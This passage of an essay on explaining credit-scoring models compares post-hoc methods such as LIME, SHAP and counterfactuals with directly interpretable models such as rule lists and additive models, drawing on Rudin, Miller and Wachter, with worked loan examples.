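| LIME | Queries | Width of the neighbourhood; number of components; what "absent" means |
| SHAP | Queries, or the model's internals for some faster versions | Whose average serves as the baseline; how to simulate absent features |
| Gradient map | Network's weights | Which score to explain; how to combine colours |
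| Covering | Queries | Size and colour of the square |

LIME's explanation can depend heavily on the width of the neighbourhood. If the network's score rises with income up to €60,000 and is flat above that, then for an applicant who earns €65,000, LIME gives income a weight near zero in a narrow neighbourhood and a clearly positive weight in a wide one. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* lists the difficulty of defining locality among the disadvantages of local explanations.

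SHAP scores also depend on the baseline, the group with which an applicant is compared. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. An income of €35,000 therefore counts in her favour if the lender compares her with all applicants, who earn €30,000 on average, and against her if it compares her with approved applicants, who earn €45,000.

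The hardest choice to see is how to treat absent features. Few models can process an application with the income left blank, so SHAP has to fill the gap with other people's incomes, and the explanation depends on which people it uses. Suppose the network receives each applicant's income and district but uses only income, giving a score of 0.80 for a high income and 0.20 for a low one. Half of all applicants have low incomes and half live in the south, where 80 per cent have low incomes. The average score is 0.50, and an applicant from the south with a low income gets 0.20.

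One way to find out what her district contributes is to keep it fixed and draw incomes from all applicants. The average prediction stays at 0.50 because the network ignores the district, so income gets −0.30 and the district gets 0. The other way is to draw incomes only from people in the south. The average then falls to 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32. Adding the district before her income changes the average by −0.18, and adding it after her income changes nothing. The district gets the mean of these two changes, −0.09, and income gets the remaining −0.21.

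Both versions use the same network, applicant and formula, and both add up to −0.30. The second counts the applicant's district against her, although the network never used it. If the network used only the district and ignored income, the second version would attribute part of the district's effect to her income, which could help to hide discrimination. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but they also let users simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the first. Their proof that the scores are unique doesn't settle which version to use, because it applies only after someone has decided how to treat absent features.

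Defenders of SHAP can reply that both results are correct but answer different questions. The first shows which inputs the network uses, and the second shows how each fact about her changes the score one would expect her to get. That seems right, so a lender should state which version it used. The first seems more suitable for a refused applicant in the European Union, because the Court of Justice wants companies to describe the procedure they actually applied.

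Ribeiro and colleagues reply more generally that a user can measure how well an explanation imitates the black box and decline to show it if the match is poor. This is a real safeguard, which most human explanations lack. But LIME measures the match on the same variations, with the same weights, that it used to build the explanation. A good match applies only to the neighbourhood the user chose, and doesn't show that the choice was sensible.

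Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that one local explanation may be inconsistent with another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently for different people. They acknowledge that a readable model makes it easier to act on feedback from users. They also accept that a black box may be unacceptable, or even illegal, where the law or ethics require exact explanations, and that a readable model may be preferable if it is just as accurate. Their case is therefore strongest for developers looking for faults and for models with no readable equivalent. It is weaker for a loan applicant, who may be entitled to an exact reason and whose application contains only a few familiar facts.

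### What practitioners use

SHAP is the most common single method in most of the available counts. The evidence closest to the lender's case is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms already using AI, 81 per cent used an explanation method. The most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of the features, at 72 per cent, and Shapley values at 64 per cent. More than half of firms used at least three methods.

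Later counts are smaller and mostly concern researchers, but they show the same pattern. All 15 experts in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which covers models that process text, had used SHAP, LIME or both, and six had used gradient-based methods. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), SHAP was the most common method, with 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM, which makes saliency maps, with seven. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 scientific papers that used XAI to form new hypotheses, 39 of them with SHAP, though "SHAP" was one of the search terms, which must have raised its share. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP and LIME among the common methods in practice, along with partial dependence plots, DiCE (which generates counterfactual explanations) and permutation importance (which measures how much a model's accuracy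 depends on each feature).

Methods for explaining a trained model are popular partly because they are convenient. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of whom had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques between them. When asked why they had picked a method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited its popularity and only 10 cited rigorous research behind it. Three were trying to comply with regulations.

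Most of them were satisfied. Fifteen said that the methods had helped significantly, and 11 said that they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Only four of the 15 text experts said that the methods met their goals.

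Researchers' interests have changed faster than practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 18 per cent were about feature attribution and saliency maps, 19 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability, and 31 per cent tried to explain models through concepts that people recognise. Most of this newer work is also post-hoc, but much of it requires access to a network's internal units, which a regulator or customer with only query access doesn't have.

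## The case for using models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, May 2019) that a lender should replace a black-box model instead of explaining it. The paper is mainly about high-stakes decisions, such as those on bail, loans and medical treatment, and about finding faults in models.

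### Rudin's argument

Rudin says that by an explanation, researchers usually mean a second model that should reproduce most of what the black box does. If the second model matched the black box on every input, a lender could use it instead of the black box. If it matches on only 90 per cent of inputs, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations, or the black box behind them.

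Even a surrogate that matches a model's outputs can misdescribe how the model produces them. If a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate it fairly well with a rule that mentions race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model predicted his arrest because he is black, when it used only his age and criminal history. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, and she would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

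An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

Rudin's other objections are about how people use a black box. A judge may need to combine a risk score with facts the model never received. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge could see that omission at once if the formula were public. Long questionnaires also lead to more mistakes. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers, more than half of all questionnaires with over 130 answers will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73 per cent for 130 answers and 3 per cent for a model that needs only three.

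People might accept these drawbacks if black-box models were much more accurate than models they can read directly. Rudin's last premise is that they usually aren't, at least on data with meaningful features, and most of the dispute is about this premise.

The dilemma about matching works well against a surrogate for a whole model, but less well against a statement about one applicant. A counterfactual explanation, for example, can be exactly true without making the network unnecessary. Rudin replies that several changes could each have reversed the decision, and that the lender doesn't know whether this applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. That is true, but the lender wouldn't learn this from a readable model either. The example about race is harder to answer, because comparing outputs may not reveal that the reason given is false.

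### Optimal rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Older methods build the list greedily, choosing the rule that looks best at each step and never revising earlier choices. Rudin says these methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would do. When a greedy list predicts badly, nobody knows whether short lists are unsuited to the task or the method missed a good one.

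CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, removes this doubt. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed it to find the list d with the lowest value of:

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

Here ℓ(d) is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.005, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by more than half a percentage point.

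The analyst first prepares the conditions that rules may use, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Angelino and colleagues had about 122 conditions for the COMPAS data, which allow some 1.8 million lists of up to three rules and more than 200 million lists of four. CORELS can rule out many of these without trying them. It takes the beginning of a list, counts the mistakes those rules already make, and adds λ for each rule. Continuing the list can't bring the total below this figure, because later rules only handle cases that the earlier ones left undecided. If the best complete list so far scores 0.350 and a two-rule beginning already scores 0.352, CORELS discards every list that starts with those two rules. It also discards rules that decide too few cases, and keeps only the best order of each set of conditions. When no lists remain to examine, the best one found is provably the best for the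 training data, given those conditions and that λ.

According to Rudin, this took less than a minute on ProPublica's data from Broward County. The best-known list that CORELS has learned from these data predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
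- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 defendants in ten rounds. In each round, the method learned a list of rules from nine tenths of the records and was tested on the rest. The lists varied slightly and had three or four rules. On average, their predictions were correct for 66.5 per cent of the defendants, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. The difference is well within the variation between rounds, which had a standard deviation of almost 2 percentage points.

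COMPAS is secret rather than complex, so this comparison suggests only that the secret formula and the long questionnaire did not improve accuracy. Random forests and several other machine-learning methods also did no better than CORELS on the same data, which is more relevant to the dispute about complexity. But none of them did well. Because 46 per cent of the defendants reoffended, predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right 54 per cent of the time. The methods may have tied because it is hard to predict much from these records, in which case a short list of rules could still be less accurate than more complex models on an easier task.

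In one version, Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, but none of the optimal lists did. The lists still raised far more false alarms about black defendants than about white ones, much as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because the black defendants in the data were on average younger and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6). This doesn't make the lists fair, but people can see from them that any dispute would be about the use of age and criminal record.

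### Additive models and the patients with asthma

Rule lists have to cut a feature such as income into bands. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve instead:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

For a loan, E[y] is the probability of default, P. The function g converts it to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), so that the model can add up contributions without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. β₀ is the starting value, and each f is a curve learned from the data that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line.

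Suppose the starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. An applicant's two missed payments add 1.0, her debts add 0.6 and her income subtracts 0.3. The total is −0.9, a risk of 29 per cent. With one missed payment, which adds only 0.4, her risk would be 18 per cent. These numbers look like SHAP scores, but the model itself adds them up to reach its prediction.

A GAM can't express that debt matters more when income is low. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, therefore use an extension called GA²M, which adds terms for pairs of features:

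g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The procedure fits the single curves first, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for and adds the best ones to the model. A person can read each pair as a coloured grid.

Caruana and colleagues applied this approach to a problem from the 1990s. Researchers had wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a system that learned rules from the data produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

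Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. The records showed how patients fared after this care, but hospitals needed to know the risk before deciding whether to provide it. If a hospital had relied on a model that predicted low risk for asthmatics from these records, it could have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

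The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the features, but they couldn't tell what else was wrong. The networks might also have learned that pregnant women were at low risk, if they too had received extra care. The project chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

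Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on records of 14,199 of these patients, with 46 features. The asthma pattern appeared in one of the model's 56 graphs, and a doctor could set that graph to zero or redraw it. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed these patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The heart rate graph had an odd gap because the records gave a rate of 0 for the 91 per cent of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

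They also predicted which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC for both tasks. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died, or who returned, than to one who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
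| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. GA²M slightly beats them on pneumonia and ties with them on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues mention that the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with GA²M.

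I expect most people would agree that the pneumonia model is readable, but the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody could study it as a whole.

Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by their effect on one patient's predicted risk and show the six largest. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the top two terms were the number of earlier hospital stays (40) and the number of those in the past year (19).

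The asthma case is good evidence that a model can be accurate on its test data and dangerous in use. It is weaker evidence against post-hoc methods, because nobody tried one on the networks, and a partial dependence plot might have shown the same drop in risk. Being able to read the model also helped only because doctors knew the pattern made no medical sense. An additive model has a clearer advantage once someone has found the fault, because they can change the predictions directly by redrawing the curve.

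### Whether readability costs accuracy

In 2016, DARPA illustrated the call for proposals for its XAI programme with a chart that ranks types of model by how well they perform and how easy they are to explain. Deep learning is at one end, with the best performance and the worst explainability, and decision trees are at the other. Rudin reprints the chart as an example of blind belief in the trade-off. She points out that it is not based on data and its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

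Barredo Arrieta and colleagues drew a similar chart in their review but called it tentative. They agree with Rudin that complex models are not always more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the features are good. They expect a trade-off when the pattern is complicated and there are enough data to learn it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, so the two positions are closer than the word "myth" suggests.

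Rudin adds that such a chart assumes a fixed set of data, whereas analysts can improve their data once they understand a model's mistakes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on fixed data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, and the most accurate models in the end were small ones with meaningful features.

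Rudin's most relevant example for a lender is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model she had helped build won the FICO Recognition Prize. However, she gives no figures and is describing her own team's success.

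Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set contains all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the set's size with the Rashomon ratio, the set's share of all the models under consideration.

Suppose a lender is considering a million models, and 20,000 of them, or 2 per cent, come within one percentage point of the best. If 500 of the million are short enough to read, and they are as likely to be good as the rest, about ten of them will be among the 20,000. If short models tend to be worse, there may be none. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* relies on certain assumptions to prove that the near-best models include simpler ones, so a lender has a reason to look for one but no guarantee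 of finding it.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ratio is often large for data on lending, criminal justice and health, and traces this to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes, and to how analysts train models on noisy data. Whether a borrower repays, for example, may depend on an illness that no model could foresee, however complex. This explanation fits the COMPAS data, where every method was wrong about a third of the time. It gives much less reason to expect that a simple model could recognise dogs in photographs, where the right answer is rarely in doubt.

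A large Rashomon set also means that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find easiest to understand, but a refused applicant may object that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

### Comparisons since 2024

Recent studies of tabular data (rows and columns, like loan records) mostly support Rudin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers 216 real data sets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting one of two labels, with over 14,000 model evaluations. On the numerical tasks, the best readable methods were explainable boosting machines, which are a kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. On the tasks with two labels, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", no method was consistently best, so a lender has to try several readable methods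 rather than choose one by reputation. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

All the methods in that study are readable, so it doesn't measure what a lender would lose by giving up a black box. It cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, but notes that the comparison used a narrow selection of data sets.

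*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) is more cautious. It says that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small data sets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. It also notes that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, so a lender that shows its additive model to be as good as a neural network may not have compared it with the strongest alternative.

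For images, Rudin's main example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might find that the head resembles a typical clay-coloured sparrow's head and the throat a typical sparrow's throat, and it adds up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, though harder to train. The comparisons are an improvement on a saliency map because they are part of the network's calculation. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, which a person can't read.

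For large language models, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge, there is no known equivalent.

### Replies to Rudin

As Lipton objected, a simple model explains little if people can't understand its features, and the wolf and husky classifier is an example. Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to meaningful features, so she largely avoids this objection for loans, but not for photographs or text.

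A more practical problem is length. *No silver bullet* argues that an explanation read correctly off a decision tree or rule list can still contain many unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree refuses an applicant after checking her low income, her missed payments and her short time in her job. If the tree also refuses people with the same income and payments who have been in their jobs for years, her short time in the job did not affect the decision. A computer can remove such conditions efficiently, but then the readable model also needs an explanation procedure. Unlike a surrogate, this procedure can be exact.

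Rudin partly addresses the problem of long models. She argues that a refused applicant needs to see only one condition for refusal that she meets, such as having a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts. As with the lender that had 500 rules, this doesn't help a regulator.

Some researchers argue that high stakes can instead favor black-box models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The article also says that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. Watson and colleagues' argument is strong where a black box does save more lives. But the pneumonia project shows why better test scores don't establish that it does, since the records reflected care that patients might have lost if the model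 had been used.

The owner of a readable model may also keep it secret, because a company can hardly charge for each prediction if customers can work it out from three published rules. Rudin regards this as the obstacle that only policy can remove. She suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

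### How to settle the question for one task

The lender could hold back its most recent loans for testing, train several kinds of readable model and several black boxes on the older ones, and put equal effort into tuning each. Equal effort matters because, as Rudin observes, researchers tend to tune their own methods carefully and the competing ones badly. Supporters of readable models are tempted to do the same, so it would be better if someone with no stake in the result ran the test.

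Suppose a lender tests two models on 20,000 recent loans, and boosted trees predict 18,100 correctly while an additive model predicts 18,060. If the models disagree on 1,000 loans, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 40 about one time in five, so the lender would have no good evidence that the black box is better. A gap of 400 would be far too large to attribute to chance, and the lender would have to decide whether readability was worth that many extra mistakes.

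If a readable model performs as well as the best black box on a task, that task doesn't need a black box. If every readable model tried so far falls short, someone may still find a better one. CORELS can reduce this uncertainty by proving that no rule list built from the given conditions scores better on the training data than the one it found, but the right features or a different kind of readable model might still match the black box.

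## The case for treating an explanation as an answer to someone's question

A lender that ran this comparison would know which model to use, but it would still have to decide what to tell an applicant. Miller (2017) starts from that problem in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, because he thought most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. In his view, the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what is useful to someone who doesn't understand it.

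### How people explain things to each other

According to Miller, people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is leaving it closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) concluded that the answer must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

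An explanation that answers someone's question can be short. To explain why a program labeled an animal a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to mention the animal's six legs, although six legs alone don't make a beetle. An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon supports this. They asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained concentrated on the features that set the categories apart.

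A refused loan applicant could have several foils in mind. She may wonder why the lender refused her instead of approving her, why it refused her but approved a colleague on the same salary, or why it approved her last year but not this year. The answers might be, respectively, her debts, the colleague's longer time in the job, and a payment she missed in March. SHAP scores compare her with the average of some group, which is probably not the comparison she meant. Some philosophers doubt that every question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes.

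People who ask about an unexpected event rarely want the whole chain of causes. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a short story about a Mr Jones who dies in a car accident, and a later analysis found over 20 events and 30 causes in it. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left early. When participants completed a sentence that began "if only", they more often changed whichever detail was abnormal in their version, the route or the departure time. People also favour causes that someone could have controlled. In a similar story, a man comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Readers mostly changed his decision to stop at a bar, not the traffic that had also delayed him.

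Mentioning more causes can make an explanation worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, either 3 or 31. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when participants knew that the facts had been picked at random, presumably because people otherwise assume that anyone who mentions a fact thinks it matters. A lender that sends an applicant twenty feature scores may therefore obscure the two that decided her case.

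Miller's most surprising finding is that probabilities "probably don't matter". He supports this partly by arguing that a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about the same, because she wants a cause. A lender that says "15 per cent of people like you default" also fails to give a cause.

The experiments he cites instead test whether people prefer the most probable explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred one cause, pregnancy, to a combination of three separate causes. They may simply have thought pregnancy more likely, so Lombrozo ran similar experiments in which she told people how common each illness was. Many still chose the single cause unless the combination was much more probable. This shows that simple explanations appeal to people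 even when they are probably wrong, so designers of explanations should see this preference as a risk at least as much as a guide.

Finally, explanations are part of a conversation. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Participants chose causes they believed the other person didn't already know. Miller, following the psychologist Denis Hilton, concludes that explanations should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: be truthful, say as much as necessary and no more, be relevant, and be clear. The listener should also be able to ask follow-up questions. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, tried this with IBM's credit approval system, adding interactive explanations to a tool that had offered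 only static ones.

Most of these studies are about human actions and everyday events, not classifiers. Miller applies them to AI partly by relying on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect them to explain themselves as people do. That is plausible for a robot, but less so for a letter from a lender. The finding about foils depends least on this argument, because a refused applicant obviously has an alternative in mind.

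### Models for experts and answers for applicants

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use Miller's findings to criticise the methods that most XAI researchers were developing. They argue that a surrogate tree or a LIME explanation is more like a scientific model than an everyday explanation, because it is a simplification that holds only within limits. Newton's physics, for example, is accurate enough for most engineering, but GPS satellites need corrections from relativity. Engineers know about this limit and can work around it, but an applicant given a simplified version of the lender's network can't do the same.

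They adapt an example from Miller to show how easily this happens. Someone thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Hearing that it has three wings won't change their mind, since it could have lost one, but hearing that it has two may convince them it is a fly. The person would accept that it was a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. A single weight for "wings" can't represent these different effects.

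Mittelstadt and colleagues still see a use for such models. Someone who knows a model's limits can use it to answer many what-if questions, which makes it more informative than an explanation of a single decision. They call it a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, and it suits engineers looking for faults. But the person affected by a decision needs an explanation she can question and dispute. She also has to consider who is explaining, because the lender may want her trust more than her understanding, and could choose a reason that makes an unjustifiable refusal look sensible. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want explanations to help people argue about whether a decision was justified. A lender that uses an approximation should disclose the range where it holds and why it chose that range.

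This criticism is convincing for surrogates, but it doesn't apply to a short rule list that the lender actually uses. The alternative that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss most favourably is also one they had proposed a year earlier.

### How to find a counterfactual explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of telling someone that they were denied a loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have been offered it with £45,000. This explanation supplies a foil (being offered the loan), mentions very few features and requires no knowledge of how the model works. They want organisations to give such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when the law doesn't require it, so that people can understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

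The method looks for the smallest change to a person's record that produces the desired output. It does this by solving:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is the changed record, f is the black box and y′ is the desired score. The first term penalises a changed record whose score differs from y′, and the second penalises distance from the original record. The computer keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. It starts with a small λ and increases λ until the changed record's score is close enough to y′.

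To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The sum runs over the features. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person's value is from the median. A change of €6,000 therefore adds less to the sum when the feature varies a lot between people.

Suppose the lender approves applicants who score at least 0.50. This applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and scores 0.35. Her score rises by 0.025 for each additional €1,000 of income or each €1,000 less of debt. She could reach 0.50 by earning €6,000 more or owing €6,000 less. The median absolute deviation is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debt.

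| Changed record | Score | Distance | Total if λ = 10 | Total if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.35 | 0 | 0.225 | 22.5 |
| Income of €36,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Debts of €6,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

When λ is 10, the unchanged record has the lowest total, but it is useless because the lender refused it. Raising λ to 1,000 makes missing the target add far more to the total than changing the record does, so the record with the higher income now has the lowest total. The lender can then confirm the explanation by running the changed record through the network.

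The explanation the applicant gets depends on how distance is measured. If debts varied more, with a median absolute deviation of €12,000, paying off €6,000 would have a distance of only 0.50 and would replace the higher income as the answer. If the lender squared each feature's scaled change before adding them up, the best answer would change both features, to an income of €34,800 and debts of €10,800. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared sum because it tends to change only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

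They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they asked what changes would have produced an average prediction. Their early attempts gave impossible results, including a negative grade average and race values between black and white. After they restricted race to the two recorded values and used the distance above, the explanations became readable. The three white students in their table would have needed only a different exam score, while the two black students would also have needed to be white.

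Nobody can act on that explanation, but it is strong evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that an explanation that leaves out race does not show that the predictions were independent of it. The explanations for the white students don't mention race, although they explain predictions from the same network.

### Choosing among true answers

The applicant in the example has two true explanations, one about income and one about debt. A real model with twenty features could have hundreds. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied explanations, which the computer can find by starting its search from different random records. They also accept that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, an objection Rudin later raised.

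Giving the applicant several explanations helps her only if the lender chooses them fairly. Suppose the network would also have approved her if she had lived in a different district. The lender could send her only the explanations about income and debt, both true, and she would have no reason to suspect that her address mattered. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about this kind of selection, which checking each statement against the network would not expose. A regulator could limit the lender's choice by fixing the distance measure and the number of explanations in advance. But Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are likely to work better than explanations of individual decisions for finding discrimination.

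A more basic objection to Miller's approach is that an answer can satisfy someone and be false. He invites this objection when he writes that if a system's purpose is to gain trust, persuading people could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause, and a less likely explanation might be better if it is more convincing. Elsewhere, though, he says that truth is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and Grice's first rule is not to say what one believes to be false. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) describes a stricter account by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which explaining means giving a correct answer to an open question with the intention of producing understanding, so a convincing falsehood would not be an explanation.

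Miller's findings are best used only to choose among true answers. This keeps nearly everything useful in his review but means dropping his remarks about trust. Those remarks would do the most harm in a case like the lender's, where the company benefits if a refused applicant accepts a false reason and goes away.

### Changes that a person cannot make

A counterfactual explanation can be true of the model but useless as advice, such as when a loan applicant would have been approved if they were younger. The simplest remedy is to restrict the search for counterfactuals, for instance by fixing age, allowing time in the job only to increase, and limiting income to values that occur in the data. Wachter and colleagues limited features in this last way when they applied their method to a model of diabetes risk.

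These limits don't ensure that the changed record describes a possible person, and the problem is severe for images. A search for the smallest change to a photograph usually produces an adversarial example, an image with barely visible alterations that fool a deep network. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) presents counterfactual explanations as applying Miller's principles, and also examines why these explanations produce adversarial examples in deep networks. Wachter and colleagues concede that the method needs more research before anyone can rely on it for images.

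For loans, the greater difficulty is that one change causes others. The explanation about income assumes everything else stays the same, but the applicant may need a new job to earn €36,000, and her years in the current job would then fall to zero. If that lowered her score by 0.05, she would score 0.45 and the lender would refuse her again, so she would need €38,000. A suggested change may also raise her score without making her a safer borrower, like the bank balance inflated for a day. Opening a savings account might do this if careful people tend to have one, and the lender might then drop the feature before she reapplies.

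Wachter and colleagues reply that a causal model of people's lives would be extremely hard to build and to explain to the public, and that some uses don't need one. Someone checking her records for mistakes can treat each entry separately. If Anne, whose salary was recorded with two digits transposed, learned that a higher salary would have got her the loan, she might check the figure and find the error. This is a good defence of using counterfactual explanations to understand or contest a decision, but a poor defence of using them as advice.

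To produce advice, researchers have added causal relations to the search. Karimi cites his 2020 and 2021 work on this in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026), which argues more broadly that XAI needs causal models. The search then covers actions, such as taking a new job, and calculates their effects on income and years in the job before running the network. The applicant would be given a figure of about €38,000 instead of €36,000, provided that the lender's assumptions about cause and effect were right.

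### Evidence for and against each option

Miller later questioned whether a system should justify its own recommendation at all. A doctor or loan officer who receives a recommendation with an explanation may follow it too readily, or may distrust the system and ignore it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", in which people consider the options themselves and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. A loan officer inclined to approve an application could ask for the evidence for and against approval, then do the same for a refusal or a smaller loan.

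One way to produce such evidence is called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is usually defined as:

log( P(e | h) / P(e | not h) )

If 30 per cent of borrowers who defaulted had missed two payments, compared with 10 per cent of those who repaid, two missed payments have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of default. If 20 per cent of those who defaulted and 40 per cent of those who repaid had been in their jobs for six years, six years in a job has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. The officer sees both weights and has to decide how they apply to this person.

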